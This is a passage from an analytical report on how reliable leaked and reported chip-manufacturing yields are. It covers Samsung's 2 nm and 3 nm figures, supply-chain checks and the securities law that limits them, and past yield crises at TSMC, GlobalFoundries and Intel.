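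Research firms sell subscriptions and use free articles to advertise them. SemiAnalysis, for example, mentions in a newsletter that Samsung's foundry has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain and says it discussed this in its Foundry Model. Research firms also sometimes publish reports that they did not research themselves. TrendForce's news service operates separately from its analysts and summarises other outlets. In June 2026, TrendForce (2026) reported that Google was considering Samsung for parts of a future AI chip, citing Business Korea, which had cited The Information.

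Yield figures on social media often appear without a source. IBTimes UK's *Samsung Foundry Wins Trust Over Intel as Clients Eye Taylor Facility Shift* embeds a post of 15 January 2026 in which an investor argued that most 2 nm demand had to go to TSMC because Samsung's yields were "still 20-30%". The quoted text gives no source for the range.

### How a supply-chain check works

To make a supply-chain check, an analyst first lists the companies that sell a foundry machines and chemicals, test and package its chips, or buy the chips. The analyst then asks people at each company what they can observe, such as how many wafers arrived last month or whether a customer has cut its orders. Few of them know the yield, so the analyst has to calculate it.

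A yield estimate can be off by several percentage points even if everyone the analyst spoke to was honest and accurate. Suppose a packaging contractor says it received 1.1 million good dies. The analyst infers from a materials supplier's figures that the foundry processed 5,000 wafers, and thinks each wafer holds 400 dies. The estimated yield is 55%. If each wafer actually holds 440 dies, the yield is 50%. If the die count is right but 500 of the wafers have not yet been tested, the yield is 61%.

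Securities law limits what the analyst can do with the answers. In the United States, investors may not trade on important unpublished information that someone disclosed in breach of a duty. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Dirks v. SEC*, a person who receives such a tip is generally liable only if the insider personally benefited from giving it and the recipient knew, or should have known, about the breach. Analysts may combine public facts with unpublished details that are individually too minor to matter to investors, a principle lawyers call the mosaic theory. Such details probably include a supplier's remark that a delivery slipped by a month, but not a customer's spreadsheet of test results.

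Analysts often find sources through expert networks, firms that charge investors to talk to industry employees. In December 2010 US prosecutors charged a supply-chain manager at AMD and an account manager at TSMC with passing on confidential sales data through one of these networks. Both later pleaded guilty. Samsung's shares trade in Seoul, where the law also forbids trading on important unpublished information by insiders, business partners and people who get it directly from them.

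Whether a yield counts as important depends on the company. *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* (권, 2026) reports that memory brought in 140.7 trillion won of the Samsung chip division's 147.1 trillion won in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A five-point change in the 2 nm yield would hardly affect Samsung's share price, but it could matter a lot to investors in a small testing contractor.

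These rules cover trading and tipping, so a reporter who publishes a leaked yield without trading rarely breaks them. The employee who leaked it may have broken a confidentiality agreement or a trade-secret law. An analyst who has seen an exact test result therefore has good reason not to print it, which may partly explain why published figures tend to be round and vague.

### Samsung's 2 nm figures

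In September 2026, ChosunBiz published a tidy series of yield figures, which 鲍 relayed in Chinese. The yield rises from about 30% in mid-2025 to between 50% and 60% in January 2026, 55% in August and then nearly 60%. The report attributes the figures only to unnamed industry insiders and doesn't tie them to a particular die or test.

Only the last figure is clearly new. In January, ZDNet Korea had already reported the rise from about 30% to the fifties, as Newsquawk's *Samsung Electronics (005930 KS) has successfully increased the yield* shows. The relayed text describes 55% as what the market generally believed. Busan Ilbo had published that number in April, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* repeated it in August without naming a source. ChosunBiz may have checked the older figures with its own contacts, but readers can't treat the four figures as separate measurements.

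Reports from the time are much less tidy. The table relies on English-language coverage of the original reports: TechPowerUp for the first ChosunBiz report, TrendForce for The Bell and Busan Ilbo, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Hits 55–60% 2nm Yields* (2025) for Chosun Daily, SamMobile (2026) for ZDNet Korea, and Wccftech for Korea Economic Daily.

| Published | Outlet | Yield on Samsung's 2 nm process | Source given | Die or test |
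|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ChosunBiz | above 40% in trial production | unnamed | not stated |
| Sept 2025 | The Bell | about 50%, up from 30% in Q1 | unnamed | phone processor, no test |
| Nov 2025 | Chosun Daily | 55–60% | industry sources | not stated |
| Jan 2026 | ZDNet Korea | just over 50% | "internal and external evaluations" | Exynos 2600, no test |
| Early 2026 | Chosun | under 40% | KeyBanc | not stated |
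| March 2026 | Korea Economic Daily | 60%, up from 20% in late 2025 | not stated | Exynos 2600 lower, below 50% on average |
| April 2026 | Busan Ilbo | about 55%, or 40% after later steps | unnamed | no die; before and after back-end processing |
| Sept 2026 | ChosunBiz | close to 60% | industry insiders | not stated |

Published yield figures for the second half of 2025 alone range from 20% to 60%. For a 100 mm² die, the Poisson formula gives corresponding defect densities of 1.6 to 0.5 per cm². News outlets also reported a yield of around 60% three times in ten months, in November, March and September.

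Different dies may explain part of this. In March, SamMobile (2026) wrote that Samsung might have reached a 60% yield "for some chips". Samsung's 2 nm customers include two Chinese makers of cryptocurrency-mining equipment. If the Exynos 2600 yielded 50%, a chip with about three-quarters of its area would yield 60% on the same process.

Other figures come from different stages of production. When The Bell reported 50%, Samsung had just begun processing wafers for mass production, and the first would not leave the factory until late October or November. The 50% must therefore describe trial wafers or be a forecast. A similar difference could explain why ChosunBiz gave two figures for mid-2025, one above 40% and the other about 30%.

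Busan Ilbo's two figures imply that 27% of the dies that passed the first test were lost later, which is a lot for packaging alone. Gülen (2026), in *Samsung 2nm yield hits 55% but remains below mass production goal*, attributes the loss to packaging and to sorting chips by performance, which would make the 40% closer to a sellable yield. Speed and power limits may well matter on this process. 鲍 writes that the Exynos 2600 used more power than Qualcomm's latest chip in some tests, and that Samsung's engineers have since concentrated on power and heat.

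### What Samsung and its customers said

Samsung (2026) announced in January that it had begun mass production of its first 2 nm products but gave no yield figure. On the accompanying call, it said it had met its yield and performance targets before mass production, according to ZDNet Korea's account in Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry Reportedly Expects 30%+ 2nm Order Growth in 2026* (2026). It did not publish the targets. In July, it listed better yields among the reasons for the foundry's improving profitability, 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 "파운드리 흑자전환 가까운 시일 내 가능*.

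Samsung revealed more on the October call, saying that the base die of its newest AI memory, made on its 4 nm process, had reached one of the best yields in the foundry's history. *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동* (권, 2026) listed stabilising the 2 nm yield among the work still to do. This contrast probably reflects a real difference between the two processes, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 50% and 60%.

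Customers have said even less about yield. *As 3nm GAA yields stabilize, Samsung Electronics fcuses on 2nm process* (Chun and Kim, 2025) reported in May 2025 that Nvidia and Qualcomm had nearly finished evaluating the process. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said in January 2026 that the company was in talks with Samsung and had finished its design work, but by late September it had not signed. In December Lee still treated yield as the condition for winning Amazon and Google as customers.

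Orders are weak evidence of yield. Sohail doubted KeyBanc's estimate, reasoning that Tesla would probably not have signed a contract worth billions of dollars with a foundry yielding below 40%. But when Tesla signed in July 2025, the yield was about 30%, according to ZDNet Korea and ChosunBiz. Tesla's chips were not due for volume production until much later, so it was counting on future yields.

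### One report, many articles

In January 2026, the 50% figure from one ZDNet Korea report appeared in at least five other places. SamMobile credited ZDNet Korea, writing that its report "claims" the yield had passed 50%. Newsquawk's headline also credited ZDNet, but its commentary treated the increase as a fact. Sohail, in *Samsung Progresses To 50% Yields On Its 2nm GAA Process*, noted that the figure had not changed since September. Design & Reuse's *Samsung perfecting 2nm Exynos 2600 yields, TSMC eyes 1.6nm in 2026* (2026) wrote that yields had "just hit a turning point". Particle.news' *Samsung Reaches 50% Yields on 2nm Chips* gave a starting point of 37% in November 2025, although Chosun Daily had reported 55–60% that month.

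The Bell's story had spread in the same way the previous September. TrendForce kept the word "estimated" and the warning that yields vary with die size. Tsai and Strom's headline, *Samsung advances Exynos 2600 production as 2nm yield rises to 50%*, omits both. Wccftech wrote that the number "has reached 50 percent" and was nowhere near an "ideal range". Fudzilla's *Samsung fires up 2nm Exynos 2600 for Galaxy S26* (2025) credits The Bell but puts "ideal range" in quotation marks, which suggests that its writer worked from Wccftech.

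Headlines omit the most information about a figure's source and scope. In March 2026 Chen wrote "reportedly" in the first sentence of *Samsung's 2nm yield surpasses 60%, tripling in 6-month span*, but not in the headline. The headline also gives the figure for the whole process, although SamMobile limited it to some chips. The Chinese headline on the September story likewise states the figure of nearly 60% as fact, and ChosunBiz and its insiders are mentioned only in the text.

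Yield targets are sometimes later reported as results. In 2025 PhoneArena's *Samsung Foundry needs yield to hit 70% on 2nm node* gave 70% as a goal, when trial yields were around 30%. On 30 January 2026 TokenRing's *Samsung Hits 70% Yield on 2nm GAA (SF2P)* reported that Samsung had "confirmed" 70% on the second version of the process after its quarterly results. Samsung's results, published the day before, contain no such figure and describe the ramp-up of that version as a plan for 2026. The writer may have combined the old goal with Samsung's remark about meeting its targets. A newspaper's website carried the article with a notice that its accuracy was not guaranteed.

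A yield claim can also begin as an inference. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' First 2nm Chip to Launch This November*, an exclusive from April 2025, cited a source familiar with Samsung for the production date and treated that date as a sign that yields were stabilising. TechPowerUp (2025) listed the article as a source alongside TrendForce and Wccftech, which both regularly summarise other outlets, so all three sources may trace back to a single conversation.

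### Grading a leak

A simple way to compare leaks is to score each one from 0 to 2 on four criteria.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Industry sources", or nobody | Someone close to the company or product | Someone who handles the test results |
| Specificity | A process and a percentage | Also the die, the test or the date of the wafers | All three |
| Independence | Repeats an earlier report | Original report with its own source | Two original reports whose sources could not have copied each other |
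| Record | None, or earlier figures that conflict | Earlier claims about dates, products or customers proved right | Earlier yield figures proved right |

The Bell's 50% figure scores about 4 out of 8 because its sources knew Samsung's production schedule, the figure refers to a phone processor, the report was original, and the Exynos 2600 did go into the Galaxy S26 as it predicted. ZDNet Korea's 50% gets 3, including a point for access because it refers to internal evaluations. ChosunBiz's figure of nearly 60% gets only 1, for being an original report. The outlet doesn't say who its insiders are or which die or test the figure refers to, and its reports about mid-2025 contradict each other. The investor's post on X gets 0. None of the leaks can earn full marks for record, because Samsung has never published a 2 nm yield to check them against.

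Independence is the hardest criterion to judge. Two papers with different sources may still print the same number if each reporter asked whether the yield was "still about 55%" and the source agreed. Disagreement over details can be a sign of independence. Korea Economic Daily put the yield in late 2025 at 20%, well below ZDNet Korea's starting point of 30%, so it probably wasn't copying ZDNet. Identical phrases, or the same set of side details, suggest copying.

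A much stronger leak would combine a test engineer's count of passing Exynos 2600 dies from wafers finished in a stated month with a packaging firm's shipment records showing the same yield. Anyone who supplied both would risk losing their job and possibly being prosecuted.

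## Did outsiders read earlier yield crises correctly?

Samsung's 2 nm yields are still secret, but outsiders' claims about three older crises can be at least partly checked, because a company eventually admitted the problem: TSMC's 40 nm process in 2009, GlobalFoundries' 32 nm process in 2011 and Intel's 10 nm process in 2018. In each case outsiders suspected trouble before the admission, but they were much less reliable on how low the yields were and how long the trouble would last.

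### TSMC's 40 nm process

TSMC (2008) announced volume production at 40 nm in November 2008. Its early customers included the two main designers of graphics chips, Nvidia and AMD, and both soon fell behind schedule. SemiAccurate, a news site founded by Charlie Demerjian, pointed out that AMD's first 40 nm graphics chip, the RV740, came out in late April 2009, five months after the date on a roadmap slide. It counted Nvidia's first 40 nm chips as eight months late. By its own account, SemiAccurate had started writing about the delays a year earlier, when "people laughed". It blamed leakage, the current that flows through transistors when they are supposed to be off. Leakage would mainly have lowered parametric yield.

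TSMC first acknowledged low yields in spring 2009, and only because an analyst asked. In the prepared remarks in TSMC's *Q1 FY2009 Earnings Call Transcript* (2009), chief executive Rick Tsai described 40 nm as "ramping very fast, ramping well". In his answer to the analyst, he conceded that there had been "difficulties with the yields" and said TSMC understood the cause, but he didn't name it. EE Times reported the exchange in an article copied into SickBeast's forum thread *TSMC confirms 40nm yield issues*.

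Percentages began to circulate that summer. In early June, Smalley (2009), in *TSMC 40nm problems ‘have been solved’*, reported that several sources close to AMD put the RV740's yield at around 20%, and one put it lower. AMD had shipped only 40,000 of the chips to its partners, who couldn't meet demand for the graphics card that used them. This was a good leak by the standards of the previous section, since it named the chip and came with a shipment figure consistent with a low yield. The headline had weaker support, since it rested on one source's expectation that TSMC would start shipping chips from a revised process later that quarter.

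A few weeks later an analyst used supply-chain checks to estimate a yield of 20% to 30% for the process as a whole. PC Perspective's *TSMC still having problems with 40nm production* (2009) quotes the analyst's note, which EE Times had reported. The analyst suggested that the low yields might explain why TSMC had just changed its management, and that important customers were already evaluating UMC, a smaller Taiwanese foundry.

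SemiAccurate's *TSMC 40nm process is good to go* (3 July 2009) ridiculed claims that yields were still below 30%. TSMC had recently given its partners the all-clear, and the article argued, as Gelsinger did about 18A in 2024, that a process has no single yield. That argument was correct, but the all-clear lasted less than four months.

At the end of July, TSMC senior vice president Mark Liu told investors that the average yield had roughly doubled in three months, according to the transcript of the company's second-quarter call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2009 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (TSMC, 2009). Liu gave no percentages, but *TSMC claims 40nm yields have improved to 60 percent* (De Maesschalck, 2009) reported that Morris Chang, the TSMC founder who had replaced Tsai as chief executive in June, said the yield had risen from 30% to 60%.

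If Chang's figures are right, the analyst's 20% to 30% was close to the truth for April but badly out of date by July. The 20% figure for the RV740 could also have been accurate, because a particular product can yield much less than the average and sources in early June were probably describing wafers finished weeks earlier.

Liu also attributed the problem to changes TSMC had made since the 65 nm node. It had switched to immersion lithography, which prints the circuit through a film of water, and had introduced a new insulator between the wires and a new transistor material. Its engineers had also found tiny defects that their earlier inspection methods had missed. Edwards (2010), in *TSMC on 40nm and 28nm yield issues*, reported that the company's head of research, Shang-yi Chiang, later named the lithography and the insulator as the main causes. Neither executive mentioned leakage. SemiAccurate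 may have been right that the chips leaked, but TSMC's explanation centred on defects, which need different fixes from leakage and have different effects on large and small dies.

#### The relapse

On the 29 October call transcribed in TSMC (2009), Chang announced a new problem, "tool/chamber matching". A factory carries out the same step in many machines, each with several chambers, and all must produce the same result. TSMC had installed new machines at unprecedented speed, and they didn't match. Chang expected to fix most of the trouble by the end of the year. He gave no yield on the call, but CDRinfo's *TSMC CEO Admits 40nm Yield Issues* (2009) attributed to him the claim that yield had fallen from 60% in July to 40%.

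CDRinfo mentioned "numerous rumors" in the month before, so outsiders were about four weeks ahead of TSMC this time. They were also ahead of the customers' public statements, because AMD and Nvidia had both said their 40 nm chips were yielding well. Both companies had reason to say so, since they had graphics cards to sell and couldn't easily replace TSMC as a supplier.

The new figure soon changed as news sites repeated it. Guru3D's *TSMC's 40nm Yield Problems Affect ATI and NVIDIA* and Softpedia's *NVIDIA and AMD to Be Affected by TSMC's 40nm Yield Problems* both relayed a DIGITIMES report and wrote of a 40% drop in yield. Starting from 60%, a drop of 40% would leave 36%, and a drop of 40 percentage points would leave 20%. A reader with only these articles could be wrong by a factor of two about a number the chief executive had apparently given in public.

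TSMC's accounts gave a better measure of the damage. Chang told investors that the 40 nm trouble had cut the third quarter's gross margin by about 1.5 points, or about 1.3 billion Taiwan dollars on sales of 89.9 billion. The node brought in little more than 4% of wafer revenue, so the trouble cost TSMC roughly 40% of its 40 nm revenue. Chang forecast a loss of 2 points for the fourth quarter, when the node turned out to contribute 9% of wafer revenue. The total cost would have been higher, but only about a quarter of the node's revenue. Investors who looked only at the margin loss would have thought the problem was getting worse.

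The loss of margin also suggests that TSMC bore some of the cost of bad dies, perhaps by scrapping wafers, giving discounts or charging some customers only for good dies. Chang later confirmed in Acquired's interview *TSMC Founder Morris Chang* (2025) that TSMC had compensated at least one customer, Nvidia. He recalled that everybody on 40 nm had suffered from the manufacturing problem. His predecessor had offered Nvidia nothing to settle a dispute over the node, but about a month after returning as chief executive, Chang offered it more than $100 million, which it accepted.

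#### When did it end?

In January 2010 TSMC twice said the problem was over. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Claims 40 nm Yield Issues Resolved* (2010) reported Liu as saying that the chambers now matched and that production quality was almost as good as at 65 nm. Eight days after that article, on the call in TSMC (2010), Chang called the chamber problem "completely fixed". But he also said that 40 nm was still a difficult node with a gross margin below the company's average, and that he expected it to catch up by the end of the year.

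The customers' suppliers and partners were gloomier. APH Networks' *Yields for 40nm Still Below 70%* (2010) put the yield only slightly above the 60% or so that TSMC had given in November. According to PC Perspective's *TSMC causing your GPU prices go*, graphics-card makers told DIGITIMES that shortages, caused mainly by low yields, would probably last until May. Both sides could be right, since TSMC had fixed one fault but yields still needed to improve.

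By then, though, a shortage of graphics cards was no longer good evidence of low yields. Chang said that TSMC was also short of capacity and that its unfilled orders on advanced nodes were "a huge number". Softpedia's *Process to become problem-free only in Q2-Q3 2010* (2010) quoted the view that output had been "all about the yields" until December, and that TSMC had made many improvements since. Yield probably explained less of the shortage in February than in October, although the shelves were empty in both months.

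The PC Perspective article also gives defect densities that are easy to misread because they are per square inch. TSMC reported a fall from 0.3–0.4 defects per square inch to 0.1–0.3. A square inch is 6.45 cm², so the earlier range is only 0.05 to 0.06 per cm². Under the Poisson model, a 500 mm² die would have yielded 73% to 79% before the improvement, which is hard to reconcile with a year of complaints.

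TSMC was probably quoting the defect density for each critical layer, a convention that Leachman describes. With ten such layers, the same die would have yielded 7% to 12% before the improvement and 12% to 47% after it. The number of layers is a guess, but this reading fits the shortages far better.

The most extreme figure came from Techgage, which repeated a rumour that GF100, a large Nvidia graphics chip due that spring, had a yield as low as 2%. Softpedia's *40nm Yields lower than 50% force NVIDIA to reduce number of CUDA* cited sources who blamed yields below 50% for Nvidia's decision to enable only 480 of the chip's 512 cores in its best model.

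These numbers and TSMC's 60% could all be correct. Under the Poisson model, a process that yields 40% on a 100 mm² die yields 1% on a 500 mm² one, or 7% if defects cluster with α = 2. So 2% could have been the share of perfect dies on early wafers, while a much larger share was good enough to sell with some cores switched off. Nobody specified which dies counted, so the rumour can't be called right or wrong, and it was useless for predicting how many cards Nvidia could deliver.

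### GlobalFoundries' 32 nm process

GlobalFoundries' trouble first became visible in April 2011, when AMD switched to good-die pricing, which Goodhead took as a sign of poor yields. Shimpi (2011) wrote in *AMD Confirms 32nm Yield Issues at Global Foundries* that he had heard rumours of poor yields "for a while" before AMD confirmed them. Neither Goodhead nor Shimpi gave a yield percentage.

AMD confirmed the yield problems in a warning to investors on 28 September 2011. It cut its forecast for quarterly revenue growth from 8–12% to 4–6%, and for gross margin from about 47% to 44–45%. AMD (2011) attributed the shortfall mainly to "yield, ramp and manufacturing issues" at GlobalFoundries' factory in Dresden, which had limited the supply of Llano, a processor with built-in graphics.

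That statement confirms that there was a yield problem but not how much of the shortfall it caused. "Ramp" is how fast the factory increases output, and a slow ramp can cause a shortage even if yields are good. AMD also received fewer 45 nm chips than it expected, because the factory used some of the same machines for both nodes. An outsider who noticed the missing 45 nm chips might have wrongly blamed 45 nm yields. Silicon UK reported that a 32 nm server processor, Interlagos, had also shipped later in the quarter than planned.

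AMD was unusually well placed to know about GlobalFoundries' yields. It owned about 9.6% of the company at the end of that quarter and could still name a member of its board, according to the call transcribed in AMD (2011). Although AMD had an obvious motive to blame its supplier, it would have gained little by inventing a fault in a company it partly owned. Both companies had also taken the risk of bad yields seriously months earlier, as the contract signed in April shows.

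The damage was smaller than the warning implied. AMD (2011), published on 27 October, reported revenue of $1.69 billion, up 7%, and a gross margin of 45%. Revenue was about $47 million, or less than 3%, below what 10% growth would have brought. AMD also reported record shipments of laptop processors, which included Llano and other chips.

Yields could have been well below normal despite these results. With good-die pricing, GlobalFoundries bore most of the cost of the bad dies, and as a private company it didn't publish its quarterly margin. AMD's accounts mainly recorded its lost sales. If the factory had run enough extra wafers to make up for the bad dies, AMD might have lost no sales, however low the yield.

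In October 2012 AMD cut its gross margin forecast from 44% to 31%, largely because of an inventory write-down of about $100 million, as Notebookcheck's *AMD may lay off 30% of workers after poor Q3 results* (2012) shows. AMD had more chips than it could sell, and it blamed weak demand. The write-down hurt the margin far more than the 2011 chip shortage had, so an analyst who treated every large charge as a sign of bad wafers would have dated the yield crisis a year too late.

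Neither company published a yield for Llano, so nobody outside can say how bad the yields were or exactly when they recovered.

### Intel's 10 nm process

Outsiders knew about Intel's delays long before they knew the cause. According to a report in The Verge, quoted on a page at UC Davis, Intel planned to release Cannon Lake, its first 10 nm processor, in 2016. In July 2015 it postponed the chip to the second half of 2017, and it then missed that date for volume sales. Each delay gave outsiders a reason to suspect the yields. But a design fault or a decision to keep selling the older product can also delay a processor, and Intel's 14 nm chips were selling well.

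On 26 April 2018, in Intel's *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), chief executive Brian Krzanich said that yields were improving more slowly than Intel had anticipated and that volume production would move from the second half of 2018 into 2019. In the press release, Intel (2018), the sentence on the delay gives the new date but no reason. As with TSMC in 2009, investors learned more from the call than from the prepared announcement.

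DV Hardware quotes Krzanich's explanation that 10 nm was Intel's last node without EUV, the newest type of lithography. Without it, Intel had to print the finest layers in several passes, and the extra steps produced defects. Hexus' *Intel Q1 2018 breaks revenue records* (2018) reported that Intel admitted on the call that it "bit off a little too much". Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* noted that Intel wouldn't promise volume production in the first half of 2019, so a further delay was quite possible.

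#### The chip without graphics

In May 2018 buyers could examine the Core i3-8121U, a Cannon Lake laptop processor with two working cores and its built-in graphics switched off. The obvious explanation was that yields were so low that Intel was selling whatever it could salvage.

The missing graphics are stronger evidence of some serious fault than of a particular defect density. If random defects had been the only problem, some dies would have had working graphics even on a terrible process. At 3 defects per cm², for example, the Poisson model gives a 30 mm² graphics unit a 41% chance of having no defects. Intel would have had good reason to sell those dies as a better model. Instead, it sold the chip without graphics, which suggests that the graphics failed systematically, missed their speed or power limits, or had a design fault. Intel may also have wanted a single simple model for a product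 it never meant to sell in quantity.

The chip did show that Krzanich's claim to be "shipping in low volume" was literally true, though not very informative. SemiAccurate's *When is Intel’s 10nm process scheduled for* (2018), also from May, accepted that Intel was technically shipping 10 nm chips and asked when the shipments would amount to more than "a PR stunt". This was a fair description on the evidence available that spring.

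#### Was the process dead?

On 22 October 2018, SemiAccurate went much further in *Intel kills off the 10nm process* (2018), which claimed that Intel had just "pulled the plug" on 10 nm and called the decision good for the company. Tyson (2018), in *Intel asserts that it is "making good progress on 10nm"*, described the sources as industry "moles" and quoted the argument that the process would never be financially viable.

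Intel denied the report the same day. In a statement reproduced in CRN's *Intel Denies Report Stating 10nm CPUs Are Dead* (2018), it called reports that it was ending work on 10 nm "untrue" and said yields were improving in line with the timeline it had given at its last results. The denial of cancellation was specific and could soon be checked, but Intel gave no yield figure, so its claim of improvement would have been true whether yields had risen from 5% to 10% or from 50% to 60%.

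Feldman (2018), in *Intel on Defensive Again Regarding Chip Manufacturing Plans*, suggested that the truth might lie somewhere between SemiAccurate's account and Intel's, but SemiAccurate's headline was wrong on the main point. Intel began shipping Ice Lake, a 10 nm laptop processor with working graphics, in volume in 2019, as it had said it would. It later made server and desktop chips on newer versions of the process, and its Kiryat Gat factory was still making 10 nm data-centre chips in 2026.

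SemiAccurate's complaint about the economics of 10 nm has held up better than its report that the process was ending. In March 2020 Intel's finance chief, George Davis, told investors that 10 nm would be less productive than either 14 nm or 22 nm. The report could also be defended on the grounds that Intel gave up on the version used for Cannon Lake and succeeded with a revised one. But readers of a story about the end of "the 10nm process" would have expected no Ice Lake, and anyone who shorted the stock of Intel's customers or planned around a cancellation would have lost money. The sources may have seen Intel abandon one version or one group of products and thought it was abandoning the whole node.

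### How outsiders did

| | TSMC 40 nm | GlobalFoundries 32 nm | Intel 10 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside signal | Late graphics chips, with reports of delays from about mid-2008 | AMD's switch to good-die pricing, April 2011 | Postponed launch, July 2015 |
| Clear admission | TSMC, spring 2009, and again in October | AMD, September 2011 | Intel, April 2018 |
| Outsiders' lead | Up to ten months, then about one month | At least five months | Nearly three years |
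| Existence of a yield problem | Right | Right | Right |
| Cause | Leakage, where TSMC blamed defects; missed the chamber problem | Little detail before AMD's warning | Intel supplied most of the explanation |
| Size | 20–30% was about right for spring, out of date by July | No published yield to check against | No published yield to check against |
| Duration | Declared over too early | Unknown | Declared permanent, wrongly |

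The long lead times make the outsiders' early readings look somewhat better than they were. A missed launch in 2015 was a reason to worry about Intel, but it didn't show that yields were low. SemiAccurate's ten-month lead in the TSMC case depends on its own recollection of when it began reporting delays. The change in AMD's contract was the most precise early signal because it dealt directly with who paid for bad dies.

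Late products, shortages and contract terms were visible before any believable yield percentage. Companies can't easily hide these signs, but things other than low yield also cause them. Yield percentages appeared only once people were looking for a problem. Company accounts came last, but TSMC's gave the clearest indication of what the trouble cost.

Outdated figures were the largest source of error in the estimates. If the reported figures are right, TSMC's yield rose from about 30% to 60%, fell to 40% and returned to about 60% between April and November 2009. An estimate that was off by only five points when measured could be off by 30 points when a newspaper printed it three months later. Knowing when the wafers were made would have improved the estimates more than better access would have.

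Outsiders also tended to assume that the latest trend would continue. In June and July 2009 the repairs seemed to be working, so Smalley's headline and SemiAccurate's article presented 40 nm as fixed. By 2018 Intel had missed its dates for years, and SemiAccurate concluded that it would never succeed. TSMC's managers made the same mistake in 2009. Liu was confident in July that the company would meet its August yield target, and his remarks gave no sign of the chamber trouble that Chang reported in October. The rapid installation of machines caused that trouble, so even someone who knew all of July's test results couldn't have forecast it from them.

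Company statements were more accurate than outside rumours on narrow factual points, such as whether Intel was still working on 10 nm, but they were a poor guide to how serious yield problems were. Tsai said 40 nm production was healthy, then admitted the yield trouble minutes later. AMD and Nvidia vouched for TSMC's yields shortly before TSMC acknowledged problems with them. None of them had to publish a false number to make yields seem better than they were.

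### The crises nobody remembers

Outsiders were right in all three cases, but these cases are famous because the trouble was real. False rumours are usually forgotten once the product arrives on time. Counting only famous crises therefore shows how often outsiders notice real problems, but not how often they report imaginary ones.

A history that covers only real yield crises omits false alarms, so readers can't tell from it how often outsiders' alarms were right. Suppose 20 new nodes go into production and four have serious yield problems. Outsiders report trouble at all four, but also at eight of the 16 healthy nodes. They have caught every crisis, but only four of their 12 alarms, or one in three, were right. With two false alarms instead of eight, two in three would have been right, but a history of the four crises would look the same.

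Some of the alarms in these three cases were false. The clearest example is SemiAccurate's report that Intel had cancelled 10 nm. The analyst who expected TSMC's customers to consider UMC was also wrong about the practical threat. In January 2010 Chang thought it "very, very difficult, if not impossible" for customers to move to another supplier, and TSMC's order backlog supported his view. The same analyst suggested that low yields might explain TSMC's change of management, which was at best half right. Chang told Acquired that the immediate trigger was that his predecessor had dismissed several hundred employees, though the dispute over 40 nm was among the problems he came back to solve.

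A careful calculation can also raise a false alarm. Cutress calculated a 32% yield for a phone-sized die on TSMC's 5 nm process, which was far too low as a guide to the following autumn. The estimate never became a famous mistake, because TSMC reported a much lower defect density within eight months.

Outsiders often struggle to tell a false alarm from a real problem that engineers fixed quickly, because companies seldom publish their old yields. If Tsai had declined to answer the analyst's question in spring 2009, and the chambers had matched that autumn, the 20% yield reported for the RV740 might now look like an unfounded rumour about a successful node.

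Hindsight can distort accounts of even well-known yield crises. *40nm crisis*, a DIGITIMES commentary by Chen and Li, describes AMD as the main casualty of TSMC's 40 nm trouble and says Nvidia recovered swiftly. In January 2010 the position looked almost the reverse. APH Networks reported that AMD's graphics division had already supplied more than two million 40 nm chips, including its newest designs, while Nvidia was shipping only small, cheap ones and had delayed GF100. AMD did lose ground to Nvidia in later years, but that doesn't show that the 2009 yields were the cause. The commentary also gives a larger settlement, "hundreds of millions", than the "more than $100 million" that Chang remembers.

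A fair test of outside estimates would start with a list of every new node at the leading foundries, made before anyone knew which would fail. Someone would then record each yield claim on the day it appeared, including claims that nothing was wrong, and compare it with what the company later disclosed. Nobody appears to have done this, and for most healthy nodes the comparison would be impossible, because a foundry that avoids a crisis rarely has to explain its yields.

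## How good were the reported yields of Samsung's 3 nm process?

Samsung's 3 nm process was the first in commercial production to use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate covers all four sides of the channel. TSMC kept the older FinFET design for its own 3 nm process and adopted gate-all-around later, for its 2 nm process. The gate in a FinFET covers only three sides of the channel, so more current leaks.

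Samsung's 3 nm process has two versions, and press reports often did not separate their yields. Samsung now calls them SF3E and SF3, but many articles use the older names 3GAE and 3GAP. Samsung (2022) announced "initial production" of SF3E on 30 June 2022. It said that SF3E would use up to 45% less power and 16% less chip area than its 5 nm process, and that SF3 would use up to 50% less power and 35% less area. Products made with SF3 went on sale two years later. Samsung gave no yield and named no customer in the 2022 announcement. Smith (2022), in *Samsung Starts 3nm Production*, called the announcement "relatively spartan" and noted that it came on the last day of the quarter.

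### The claims of 2022 and 2023

The Korea Economic Daily published two of the claims below in English, in Hwang's *Samsung’s 3 nm chip production yield rises sharply* (2023) and Kim's *Samsung improves 4 nm foundry yields, on par with TSMC* (2023). The rest come from English summaries of other reports, one by PhoneArena (*Yield on Samsung's 3nm chip production reportedly drops to a 10-20% range*) and three by Sohail for Wccftech (*Samsung 3nm GAA Yield Rate at an Abysmal 20%*, *Samsung’s 3nm GAA Yield Rate Is Said To Be Up To 70* and *Samsung’s 3nm GAA Process Needs A 70 Percent Yield To Win Orders*).

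| Published | Outlet | Version | Reported yield | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Business Post | not stated | 10–20% | not stated |
| Nov 2022 | Wccftech | not stated | 20% | not stated |
| Jan 2023 | Korea Economic Daily | first | "a perfect level" | unnamed |
| Spring 2023 | FNN | not stated | 60–70% | not stated |
| July 2023 | Korea Economic Daily | not stated | 60% | Park Sang-wook, Hi Investment & Securities |
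| Oct 2023 | Chosun | not stated | 50% | not stated |

Business Post published its 10–20% figure more than two months before production began, so the figure must describe development wafers. Later articles treated it as the yield at launch. Hwang wrote that speculation had put the yield "in the 10% range" when Samsung delivered its first chips, and Clarke's *Samsung 3nm process yield is ‘perfect’* gave 10% to 20% for the same moment. Neither cites a new source, so all three may rest on one estimate. Ganti's *Poor yields could delay mass production of Samsung's 3nm parts* (2022) reports that Business Post also thought poor yields could delay mass production, but Samsung announced production on schedule.

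The 20% yield reported in November 2022 is hard to reconcile with the "perfect level" reported on 9 January 2023. A wafer takes two to three months to get through a leading-edge factory, so few wafers started after the November report could have been finished by 9 January. One of the claims was probably wrong or out of date, unless they referred to different chips. Clarke guessed that "perfect" meant something like 80%, but the source may only have meant that Samsung had met its target.

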